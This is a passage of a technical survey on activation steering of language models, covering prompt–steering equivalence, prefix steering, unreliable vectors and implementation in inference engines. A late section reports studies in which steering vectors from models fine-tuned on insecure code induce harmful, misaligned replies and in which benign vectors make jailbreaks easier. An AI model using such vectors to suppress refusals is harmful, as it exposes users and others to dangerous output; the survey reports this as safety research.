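Suppose the last token has weight 1 and value (1, 0), and the added token would have weight 3 and value (0, 1). Together they contribute 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3). A steered token with weight 4 and value (0.25, 0.75) also contributes (1, 3), so the head's output is the same.

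A single vector has to produce both changes, because a token's key and value come from the same activation. Zhu and Zhu build it from two parts:

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t + a_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + c\,z$$

The first part moves the last token's activation toward that of the added token, which gives the right value but usually the wrong key. The second part corrects the key by adding $c$ times a direction $z$ that the value matrix maps to zero. This leaves the value unchanged, and $c$ is set so that the weight becomes $a_t + a_p$.

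The theorem requires only that some such $z$ changes the attention score, or $q^{\top} W_K z \neq 0$, where $W_K$ is the matrix that produces the keys. This condition is easy to satisfy. In gpt-oss-120b, the value matrix turns 2,880 numbers into 64, so at least 2,816 independent directions leave a head's value unchanged. The match is possible if any of them changes the score.

### Why the match gets worse with more tokens

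The vector $r$ depends on the query, which differs for every later token. Zhu and Zhu show that the same vector still matches the prompt's effect exactly if the change in the query is perpendicular to two vectors. The first is the difference between the keys of $p$ and $t$, which determines how attention divides between those two tokens. The second is the change that $r$ makes to the key, which determines how much steering multiplies the weight. In a head with 64-dimensional queries, the query can therefore change freely in 62 or 63 dimensions. If it also moves outside those dimensions, the error grows at most in proportion to how far outside it moves.

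Each extra prompt token, or extra token steered with the same vector, can add another direction in which the query must not change for the theorem to guarantee a match. With a total of 64 prompt and steered tokens, these directions can cover all 64 dimensions, and then the theorem guarantees a match only for the original query. This is a reason to doubt that steering more tokens will imitate a prompt better.

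The proof leaves out normalization and position encoding, but tests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which has both, showed the same pattern. Across 100 examples, the error grew as queries moved away from the matching set and tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens.

There are two larger obstacles to extending this result to a whole model. First, all the heads in a layer receive the same steered activation, but each may need a different $r$. The layer adds the heads' outputs, so their errors can cancel, but there may be no vector that makes the total match. Second, changing one layer alters the queries, keys and values in every later layer, but the theorem treats them as fixed. Zhu and Zhu say they have not shown that prompting and steering are equivalent in a full run.

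The researchers looked for a connection with ordinary steering vectors. For a prompt telling the model to respond safely, they computed the vector that best matched the prompt's effect across all heads in a layer, then compared it with a difference-of-means vector. The cosine similarity was positive at every layer they tested. They call the two directions highly correlated in the main text but, more cautiously, partially aligned in the appendix.

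### A prompt as steering that varies by token

Heyman and Vandeputte try to imitate a prompt's effect on the whole model with their method, which keeps one steering direction but varies its strength by token. The simpler version steers one layer. A fuller version steers every layer, and training adjusts all the layers together to keep the activations close to the prompted ones. They tested both versions on three personality traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table gives average trait scores out of 100. For a fair comparison, they set the steering strength so that the replies were as coherent as the prompted ones.

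| Method | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength varies by token, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength helped a lot when only one layer was steered. It made little difference when every layer had a vector, and fixed strengths then did about as well as prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of a constant strength to the relevant tokens.

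They also found that, in the smaller Llama, when the trait was sycophancy, their full method matched the prompted activations more closely from layer 10 onward than a second prompt asking for the same trait in different words did. This is the best evidence that steering can reproduce a prompt's effect on activations as well as on output. Single-layer vectors matched much less closely. Adding one left the activations at that layer further from the prompted ones than no steering did, though the gap narrowed in later layers.

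The full method also outscored prompting on AxBench, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the 9-billion-parameter version. It scored higher because its replies included the concept more reliably, though on the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant to the request.

The method worked better for some instructions than for others. On 12 kinds of formatting rules, the best version for Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9% of them, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Some of these rules contain a number, as in "Include two sections", and a single vector for "sections" cannot specify how many. For several other rules, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that the prompt's effect does not lie along a single direction. Combining a prompt with the single-layer method raised the score to 93.1%.

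According to Zhu and Zhu, the interventions in *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) imitate a prompt by following its contributions to the attention outputs.

### Steering only the start of a reply

A prompt also differs from full steering in timing, because the model processes it only once, before the reply begins. Zhu and Zhu therefore tested what they call prefix steering, which starts at the last prompt token and stops after a set number of tokens. One-token steering applies only at the last prompt token, while five-token steering also covers the first four tokens of the reply.

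The vectors here are ordinary differences of means, not the ones constructed in the proof. For safety, sentiment and politeness, each vector came from 100 positive and 100 negative texts. For the two formatting tasks, the researchers compared the same 50 math problems with and without the formatting instruction. They tested two ways of applying the vectors, adding them to the activation and rotating the activation to a chosen angle without changing its length.

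The models were Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. These were the five tasks:

| Task | Wanted behavior | Test of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuse a harmful request or answer harmlessly | Multiple-choice knowledge and reasoning |
| Sentiment | Reply positively to negative text | Same |
| Politeness | Reply politely to impolite text | Same |
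| Boxed answer | End a math solution with the answer in a typeset box | Accuracy on the math problems |
| Plain answer | End a math solution with the answer in plain text | Same |

The layer and strength were chosen because they gave the most control on separate questions while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's ability. Full steering had to meet the same requirement, so its settings were not chosen to damage the model's ability.

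Steering only one or five tokens generally kept much of the control that full steering gave and preserved more of the model's ability. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, longer steering made the model only slightly safer and reduced its ability more. Full steering gave the strongest control in some cases. Steering five tokens usually gave more control than steering one, but with some further loss of ability. Weakening the vector gradually or adjusting it to each token did not consistently work better than stopping early.

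Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain, unboxed answers. Zhu and Zhu think the formatting results differ because models already tend to put mathematical answers in a box, so a prompt for plain answers has to overcome that tendency. But the prompts were only a sentence long, and the one for plain answers never explicitly ruled out a box, so a more forceful prompt might have narrowed the gap. The safety test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have received a perfect safety score. The test of general ability only partly guards against this.

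A shorter intervention can partly make up for its length with more strength. If adding a vector does not change the attention weights, adding it at strength $\lambda$ to a set of tokens $S$ has the same effect on a head as adding it to token $j$ alone at strength

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

For example, if two steered tokens receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first requires four times the strength to have the same effect. When Zhu and Zhu compared steering one token with steering 128, the strength from this formula gave the closest match of those they tried. But closely matching the effect of steering all the tokens can also reproduce its side effects, so they chose the strength for their main experiments based on the model's behavior.

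It is unclear how steering one token can affect an answer that appears after a long calculation. The steered token may leave altered keys and values in the cache, which every later token can attend to, much as in cache steering. Steering may instead change the first few words of the reply, which then influence the rest. In one example, the steered model began its reply with "Sorry" and then refused, as would be expected after that word even without steering. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Removing the steered token's cached entries once the reply has begun would help test them.

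### Training vectors for a few prompt tokens

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, had reached a similar conclusion in May with trained vectors. Their method steers only the first two and last two tokens of the user's prompt, and none of the reply, so it works mainly by changing the contents of the cache. Training sets both the direction and the strength of the steering, so the strength doesn't have to be searched for separately for each vector.

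The table compares this with a vector trained the same way but added at every token of the prompt and reply. The math questions came with about 1,000 tokens of context. The last row for each model gives AxBench scores for the steered math answers.

| Model and test | Unsteered | Prompting | Every token | Four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AxBench | – | 1.075 | 0.886 | 0.905 |
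| Gemma 2 9B, math accuracy | 93.0% | 88.6% | 4.2% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, steering on math questions | – | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, AxBench | – | 1.060 | 0.982 | 1.102 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, math accuracy | 97.0% | 93.4% | 6.9% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, steering on math questions | – | 1.47 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

Steering every token left the models almost unable to solve the problems. Steering four tokens lowered accuracy much less, but still far more than a prompt asking for the same concept. Even the prompt lowered accuracy somewhat, so some loss is unavoidable when a model has to mention an unrelated topic in the middle of a calculation.

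Steering only four tokens still covers a sizeable part of a short prompt. In a smaller test with the same kind of short requests, the prompts averaged 13 to 21 tokens, so the method steered between a fifth and a third of the tokens in a prompt. With the much longer math prompts, it did worse than steering every token on both Gemma models, though not on Qwen. In the smaller test with Gemma 2 9B, steering the whole prompt raised the grade for including the concept from 1.14 to 1.41 but lowered the overall score from 0.92 to 0.71.

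Bao and colleagues warn against simply moving a vector made for full steering to a few prompt tokens, because the best directions for the two purposes differ. Zhu and Zhu, however, succeeded with ordinary difference-of-means vectors at one token after retuning the strength. The tasks may explain the disagreement. Politeness or refusal is a general tendency that the first words can establish, while AxBench requires the model to write about a specific and often irrelevant topic.

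### Can text reproduce a vector?

The matching theorem shows that a given prompt has a matching vector. Finding a prompt that matches a given vector is harder, because there are far fewer prompts than vectors. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the activations of a steered model.

All possible prompts reach only scattered points in a continuous space of activations, as with the contents of the cache. Adding a vector moves one of these points, and the moved point is extremely unlikely to land exactly on another. The proof covers difference-of-means vectors, even though they depend on the model's own weights and so are not random. It also covers a vector chosen deliberately to land on another prompt's activation, because the steered run and the other prompt's run separate again at the next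 token.

The theorem is about exact equality, so it would apply even to a vector too small to change a single word of the reply. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come. Their experiments on three models with up to about a billion parameters are therefore more informative about practical differences. The text whose activations were closest to the steered ones was usually the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply. Demonstrations could produce behavior similar to steering's, but they moved the activations further from the steered ones, so similar replies can come from different internal states.

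Mishra and colleagues use this to dispute the account in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which treats examples and steering as two ways of changing a model's belief that it should, say, take on a certain personality. For a concept $c$, its absence $c'$ and a set of examples $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

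Steering changes the first term on the right, the model's belief before it sees any examples. The examples supply the second term, the evidence. Because the terms add, a small change can have a sudden effect. Suppose the odds of the behavior start at 1 to 50. A vector that multiplies them by 5 gives a probability of 9%, and examples that multiply them by 10 give 17%, but using both gives 50%.

The paper tested this with up to 128 examples of how someone with a given personality would answer yes-or-no questions. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the Bayesian model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama 3.1 8B's actual probabilities across five personalities. This does not conflict with the theorem, because the Bayesian model predicts answers, and many different activations can lead to the same answer. The result is weaker evidence about long replies, since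 the test measured only the choice between two words.

Text that only approximately reproduces a steering vector's activations may be enough to produce the same effect. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) looked for such text to match a vector that made models answer English questions in German. On Gemma 2 2B, adding the vector directly gave German answers to 27 of 30 questions, and adding a short piece of text to each question gave 26. With text made for Qwen3 1.7B, 29 of 30 answers were in German.

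The process also worked in reverse. Akar measured how the text changed Gemma's activations, averaged the changes over the 30 questions and used the result as a new steering vector. With this vector, Gemma answered 24 of the questions in German. The match was weaker for the other behavior in the thesis, so German may be an unusually easy case. Because a user can simply ask Gemma to answer in German, the result is more interesting as evidence about the model than as a way to control it.

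Restricting the input to real words made the task harder. At half the steering strength, Gemma answered in German 53% of the time with text and 97% of the time with a soft prompt in the same position.

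## Where steering fails and what it damages

A steering vector that raises a model's average score can still move its responses to some inputs away from the wanted behavior, and researchers can see this only by measuring each input separately. Sometimes no single direction controls the behavior, so one vector will be unreliable at any strength. A vector that does produce the behavior can also damage the model's fluency, its knowledge or its refusal of harmful requests.

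### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early papers mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, checked how well these averages described individual inputs. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's attitudes and personality, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. For each question they measured the model's preference for the answer that shows the behavior, $y_+$, over the one that doesn't, $y_-$:

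$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

Tan and colleagues measured logits, which are tokens' scores before the softmax, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. An upward slope means the vector works as intended, while a downward slope means it does the opposite, in which case they call the input anti-steerable.

If one input has a slope of 3 and another has a slope of −1, the average is 1, so the vector looks moderately effective even though it works backward on the second input. All 40 datasets contained some of these anti-steerable inputs, which made up almost half of the inputs in several.

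A downward slope doesn't always change the answer. If $m$ falls from 5 to 4, the probability of the wanted answer, out of the two options, falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%. The share of anti-steerable inputs therefore overstates how often a user would notice a failure. Even so, these inputs are a reason to doubt that the vector represents the behavior itself.

The answer letters caused part of the variation in how well steering worked from one input to another. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training questions, but the model was still easier to steer when the wanted answer was B for some behaviors and A for others. Questions with yes-or-no answers showed a similar bias. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Some behaviors hardly responded to steering.

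The researchers also tried the vectors with new prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that had worked with the original prompt usually still worked, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people mostly want vectors for behavior the model doesn't already show.

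### Warning signs in the training examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same pattern in 36 datasets of this kind. Steering moved about a third of the inputs the wrong way, from 3% for the best behavior to 50% for the worst. They used the same Llama model as Tan's group, so this is more a repetition than an independent confirmation. Their new question was whether one can predict from the training examples which behaviors a vector can control.

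One useful sign of whether steering will work is how closely the differences between paired examples agree in direction. The cheerful and gloomy pairs from the earlier three-number example differed by (1, 0, 0) and (3, −2, 0), which gave the steering vector (2, −1, 0). Its cosine similarities with the two differences are 0.89 and 0.99, so both differences point roughly the same way. If the second pair had differed by (−1, −2, 0), the average would have been (0, −1, 0), which is perpendicular to the first difference. Adding that vector would produce no movement along the first difference. In Braun and colleagues' data, behaviors with high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

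The other sign is how well the vector separates the two sets of activations. Multiplying each activation in the example by (2, −1, 0) gives 3 and 7 for the cheerful texts and 1 and −1 for the gloomy ones, so the sets don't overlap. The two sets overlapped heavily for behaviors that were hard to steer. Braun and colleagues found that the distance between the two averages, relative to the spread within each set, also predicted success.

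Both checks use only the activations already collected to compute the vector, so they require almost no extra computation. They rank behaviors but don't predict which inputs steering will go wrong on.

Changing the format of the training prompts made little difference. The researchers tried seven formats, with and without answers, instructions and demonstrations, and none clearly did best. Yet vectors made from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. So nearly perpendicular vectors could have similar effects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behavior has a single direction.

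The number of examples affected stability more. With 5 to 30 examples, repeated samples gave widely different vectors even in the same format, while with 200 to 500 the cosine similarity between the vectors was above 0.99. In-context vectors often come from about five pairs, which may be one reason their results varied so much with the choice of demonstrations.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), studies the same model and datasets. It argues that the failures occur because a fixed vector is too simple to approximate a behavior that the model represents nonlinearly. The evidence fits this explanation, but noisy training data would also scatter the differences, as would a dataset that puts several distinct behaviors under one label. Tan and colleagues had raised both possibilities.

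### A small part of the vector may do much of the harm

In October 2026, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the cause in how the model responds to the vector. They picked a first word that signals the wanted behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined a loss $L$ that falls as this word becomes more likely. Changing the steering vector $v$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the loss to

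$$L(v + \delta) \approx L(v) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature. Along a few "sharp" directions the curvature is very high, so a tiny change has a large effect. Azizi and colleagues argue that this effect also varies erratically from one input to the next, because it depends on how the later layers amplify the change. Subtracting average activations does nothing to keep these directions out of a steering vector.

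They therefore found the 15 sharpest directions, $e_1$ to $e_{15}$, and removed them from the vector:

$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{15} (e_i^{\top} v)\, e_i$$

This removed 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is at least $\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 0.975.

The small change had a large effect on generated text. Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy and refusal, generating 50 replies for each of 25 combinations of task, model and layer. The cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25. At one layer of Mistral, it raised the sentiment score from 0.67 to 0.97. On Qwen2.5, the original vector, meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests, lowered the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, while the cleaned one raised it to between 88% and 98%. On sycophancy,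 the original vectors had made the models less honest, and the cleaned ones only reduced that damage.

Azizi and colleagues also claim that the sharp directions actively reverse behavior, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they steered with the sharp part alone, the unwanted first word was more likely than the wanted one on 53 to 100% of inputs, but random vectors gave rates of 60 to 86% in most conditions. The measure also doesn't subtract the gap in likelihood between the two words before steering, so a high rate may just mean that the vector failed to help.

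The baseline may also be weak, because each original vector came from only 20 pairs of texts, within the range where Braun and colleagues found vectors to be unstable. More pairs might have produced a better vector, with less to remove. Still, the improvement is hard to dismiss, because removing so little of the vector helped in all 25 cases. The calculation takes under two minutes per layer on one GPU.

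### Adapting the vector to the input

If one vector suits some inputs and not others, an obvious fix is to vary it with the input. *FineSteer* (2026) distinguishes a global steering vector, which is the same for every question, from a query-specific one, which is computed from the model's activation on that question.

The simplest version changes only the strength. The method in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) computes the strength at each layer and token from the activation $h$:

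$$h' = h + (c^{\top} h + b)\,s$$

The steering vector $s$ is computed beforehand, and training sets $c$ and $b$. If $c$ is zero, the strength is always $b$, as in ordinary steering. Unlike in Heyman and Vandeputte's otherwise similar method, the strength can be negative, so in principle training could cancel or reverse the push on inputs where the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. But the method can only move the activation along $s$.

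The flow-based method of Jin and colleagues can do that, since its network calculates a direction for each token. *Steering Vector Fields* (Li, Li and Huang, February 2026), cited in *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026), also aims for control that depends on context. These methods lose some of steering's original appeal, which was that a subtraction could replace training. Their benchmark scores are also averages, so a higher score doesn't by itself mean that fewer inputs move the wrong way.

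Another way to deal with these failures is to detect them early. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered replies from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A language model labeled each reply as successful, steered too weakly to show the concept, or steered so strongly that it no longer answered the prompt coherently. Only 11 to 23% succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. This range makes steering look less reliable than it is, because it includes strengths that nobody would choose after seeing the output.

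As the steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, but the useful range differed greatly between concepts. For some concepts, the output went from no visible change to gibberish within a small range of strengths. Surface features such as emoji and capital letters were the hardest targets. In Gemma 2 2B, difference-of-means vectors succeeded 12% of the time on these, compared with 30% on features such as asking a clarifying question and 27% on topics and personas.

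Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first few tokens of the reply. The software generates up to six tokens with steering, runs the same tokens through the unsteered model, and compares the activations across layers. One of the most useful clues was whether the difference in activations still pointed along the steering vector. With difference-of-means vectors, the classifier scored about 0.8 out of 1 for familiar concepts and 0.7 for new ones. It caught at least 87% of the cases where steering was too strong but mistook 20 to 37% of successes for cases where steering was too weak.

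For each prompt, the classifier ranked the steering strengths, and the model wrote full replies for up to 20 of them until the judge accepted one. This search achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength while generating about 11% as many tokens. A live service would still need a judge and might have to wait through several rejected replies, so the method is better suited to choosing settings in advance.

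### One behavior, several representations

Refusal has been a common example of a behavior that a single direction controls. In October 2026, Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested whether this holds for every kind of refusal (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*). They define a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both produce and suppress it, beyond which more directions add little.

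In Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a single direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests, though different ways of analyzing the same activations gave different directions that worked about equally well. Five directions were not enough to reliably control refusals that followed an instruction to decline every request, even harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fusion. The directions for safety-related refusal did not account for these refusals either. In Qwen, interventions with three or more directions also began to make the text incoherent, probably because those directions carried information that the model needed for other purposes.

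Two kinds of refusal can thus look alike in text but have different internal representations. The size of the difference is less certain because the researchers collected the two sets of activations differently. They contrasted harmful and harmless requests for safety-related refusal, but for general refusal they contrasted finished replies to the same question and read the activation at the last token. Ye and colleagues had found that activations from the end of a finished answer steer less well than those from just before it, so some of the apparent complexity of general refusal may come from that choice.

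### Undershooting and overshooting

Even when the steering direction is good, the right distance to move an activation along it can differ from token to token. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, explain this through the shape of activation space. They rotated activations toward other directions at a fixed length, as in angular steering, then passed them through a few layers and measured how fast the output changed as the angle increased. The layers were squeezing nearby activations together where the output changed slowly, and pulling them apart where it changed quickly.

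Activations from real text lay in regions of slow change, called basins, with barriers of fast change between them. Artificial activations with the same average and correlations also lay in such a region, but there were generally no barriers between them. Llama had a basin each for English, Chinese and Greek text along the directions between the languages, and the English one was the largest. Refusals and ordinary answers also fell into different basins. Pushing a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue, which fits the evidence that steering a few tokens can be enough.

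On this account, too weak a push leaves the activation in its original basin, where later layers largely undo the change, while too strong a push carries it past the intended one. To test this, the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each token so that the activation landed at the slowest-changing point of the next basin. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese or belonged to another script. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, fit any language.

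| Choice of strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Other script, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text | Other script, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference of averages | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Aimed at the basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming at the basin worked better than using the single tuned strength, particularly on web text, which the researchers had not used for tuning. The extra gain was modest compared with what ordinary tuning had already achieved. Some tokens stayed English at any strength, mostly because they completed a word that had already begun. The results support the theory better than they support the method as a practical tool, because the test covered only one next token at a time and finding the basin requires running several layers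 on many versions of each activation.

### Repetition, invented facts and lost ability

The most visible damage is incoherent text. When Fan and colleagues steered toward emoji, an overly strong vector produced a long row of emoji instead of the explanation of machine learning. Invented content is harder to spot because the text stays fluent, as in the steered summaries that added good news missing from the original article. A loss of ability may not show in a reply unless someone tests for it.

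Published results can hide this damage by reporting the best steering strength for each test. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one strength for each method on separate data and kept it fixed, as an operator would probably have to. Their benchmark checks whether the vector controls the behavior, whether the model keeps its general knowledge and reading ability, and whether the control survives changes to the prompt. They tested four methods on eight behaviors, all with multiple-choice questions.

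For refusal, full verdicts were published on contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention in four models. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the test of control, and only one passed the test of robustness. Contrastive activation addition preserved general ability in all four models, but inference-time intervention did not preserve it in any of them.

These verdicts depend heavily on the pass marks. The following figures give the average probability of the refusing answer under contrastive activation addition. For the last two columns, the researchers rewrote the question in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

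| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2-Chat, 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma, 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

Steering raised the probability in all four models, but they failed the test of control because it also requires a high final score and consistent results across inputs. Gemma was the only combination to pass the test of robustness, but its score under Base64 was no better than the others'. It kept a larger share of its original score only because it started with a lower one. All four models ended up near 0.5, about what guessing between two answers would give, so they may have been unable to read the encoded question. If so, the result would reflect a limit of these older models and would not be evidence against steering.

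A milder change, adding a role to the prompt, lowered the steered score on hallucination questions from 0.78 to 0.67 in the smaller Llama but raised the refusal score from 0.75 to 0.86 in the larger one. Steering had added only 0.08 to that refusal score, so the prompt's wording affected it more than the vector did. An operator who tuned a vector with one prompt would have to test it again after changing the prompt.

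### Steering can spread misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that a steering vector can cause the same effect in a model without that fine-tuning. To compute the vector, they ran the same prompts through the original model and a copy fine-tuned on insecure code, then subtracted the original's activations from the copy's.

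The table shows the percentage of replies to a standard set of harmful requests that were both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

The steered models gave harmful replies more often than the fine-tuned ones in every case, including two where fine-tuning had not raised the rate of such replies on this test. In Qwen3.5 27B the effect appeared in all 16 categories of harm tested, most of them unrelated to code. The steered replies also contained fewer stray pieces of code, which would make them harder to recognize as coming from a damaged model. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice had a similar effect.

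The requests in this test were harmful, so the results mainly show that the models stopped refusing. In the original work on emergent misalignment, models gave disturbing answers to ordinary open-ended questions while often still refusing direct requests for harm. The two problems may share a cause, but this test doesn't measure emergent misalignment.

The source of the vector also matters. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not produce a comparable rise, so the experiment is not evidence that steering in general causes broad harm. A 2026 study by Xiong and colleagues, which Cao's group cites, is more worrying for ordinary users. It found that vectors with innocent purposes, such as making a model write in the JSON data format, made it easier for attackers to get harmful answers.

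A low rate of harmful replies can also be misleading. As Cao and colleagues increased the steering strength on Qwen3.5 27B, the rate rose and then fell to zero, but at the highest strength only 4 of 313 replies were coherent. A safety test that ignored coherence would have counted the broken model as safe. Cao and colleagues recommend testing a model with its steering vectors switched on, since tests of the weights alone would miss the effect.

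## What software must do to apply a vector

In most research code, steering takes one line. Researchers usually run models with Hugging Face Transformers, a Python library built on PyTorch, and PyTorch lets them attach a function called a hook to any layer. The hook runs each time the layer finishes, and its return value replaces the layer's output. For ordinary steering, the hook adds the scaled vector to the layer's output by returning $h + c\,s$.

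Services with many users instead run their models in an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang. An engine processes many requests together, records GPU work in advance and reuses stored results, which lets it produce far more text per second. These optimizations can cause the one-line hook to steer the wrong user's reply or do nothing, without any error message.

### Reaching the right numbers

A hook that reads a layer's output may miss part of the residual stream. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes this problem in a library that reads activations from vLLM. In Llama-type models, vLLM saves time by combining each layer's last addition with the normalization in the next layer. Each layer therefore returns two arrays, the feed-forward output $m$ and the rest of the stream $r$. A hook that reads only the first array gets $m$ instead of the full residual stream, $m + r$.

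Adding a steering vector to the wrong array happens to be harmless, because

$$(m + c\,s) + r = (m + r) + c\,s$$

But rotating the activation, overwriting it with a task vector, and computing a vector in the first place all require the full sum. Khatri checks for the mistake of reading the wrong array by running the same small models in Transformers and in vLLM and requiring their activations to agree to within 0.1%. The mistake would produce errors about as large as the activations themselves. Anyone who computes a vector in one program and applies it in another could use the same test.

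Attention weights are harder to reach because a fast engine never stores them. It computes attention in small blocks and keeps only the weighted sum of the values. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) modifies the attention routine to save the largest weights, which lowered throughput on long texts by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for computing the weights a second time. This only reads the weights, and a method that changes them has to alter the attention routine itself.

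### Batches that mix requests

In continuous batching, an engine gathers tokens from all active requests into one array at each step, with one row per token. New requests join as others finish, and a long prompt may take several steps. A hook that adds $c\,s$ to the whole array steers every request in it.

The software has to give each row its own vector:

$$h_i' = h_i + c_{r(i)}\, s_{r(i)}$$

where $r(i)$ is the request that row $i$ belongs to. Suppose one user sent the six-token soup prompt and the model has processed eight tokens of that conversation so far. Another user sent a 12-token prompt, of which the model has processed four tokens. If the next step takes one token from the first request and five from the second, row 1 is the third token of a reply, and rows 2 to 6 are the fifth to ninth tokens of a prompt. To steer only the first user's reply, the software adds the vector to row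 1 and nothing to the others. One step later, the same rows may belong to other people.

Khatri's library rebuilds this map at every step from the engine's scheduling records. The map must include positions as well as requests, because many methods steer only the reply or only the last token of the prompt. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin released through the UK government's GitHub account, uses the same kind of records for steering. Each request can carry its own vectors, with their layers, strengths and positions, and the plugin changes only that request's rows.

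### GPU work recorded in advance

Producing one token takes a long series of short GPU operations. Normally the CPU starts each one separately, and the small delays add up. *Foundry* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a CUDA graph. The engine runs the model once while recording every GPU operation, then replays them all with a single command.

According to *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), the operations, array sizes and memory addresses in a recorded graph must stay fixed, and only the stored values may change. Engines therefore record graphs for several batch sizes and pad smaller batches to fit. *CoRun* (2026) gives the example of 31 tokens that run in a graph made for 32, with one dummy token. Prompts vary too much in length for this to work well, so engines commonly use graphs for decoding and start operations individually during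 prefill.

Hooks are Python functions that run on the CPU, and replaying a recorded graph doesn't call them. If a hook is attached when the engine records the graph, the step that adds the vector may become part of the graph, but the code that decides which request gets which vector doesn't run during replay. Khatri's library avoids this problem by running vLLM without graphs.

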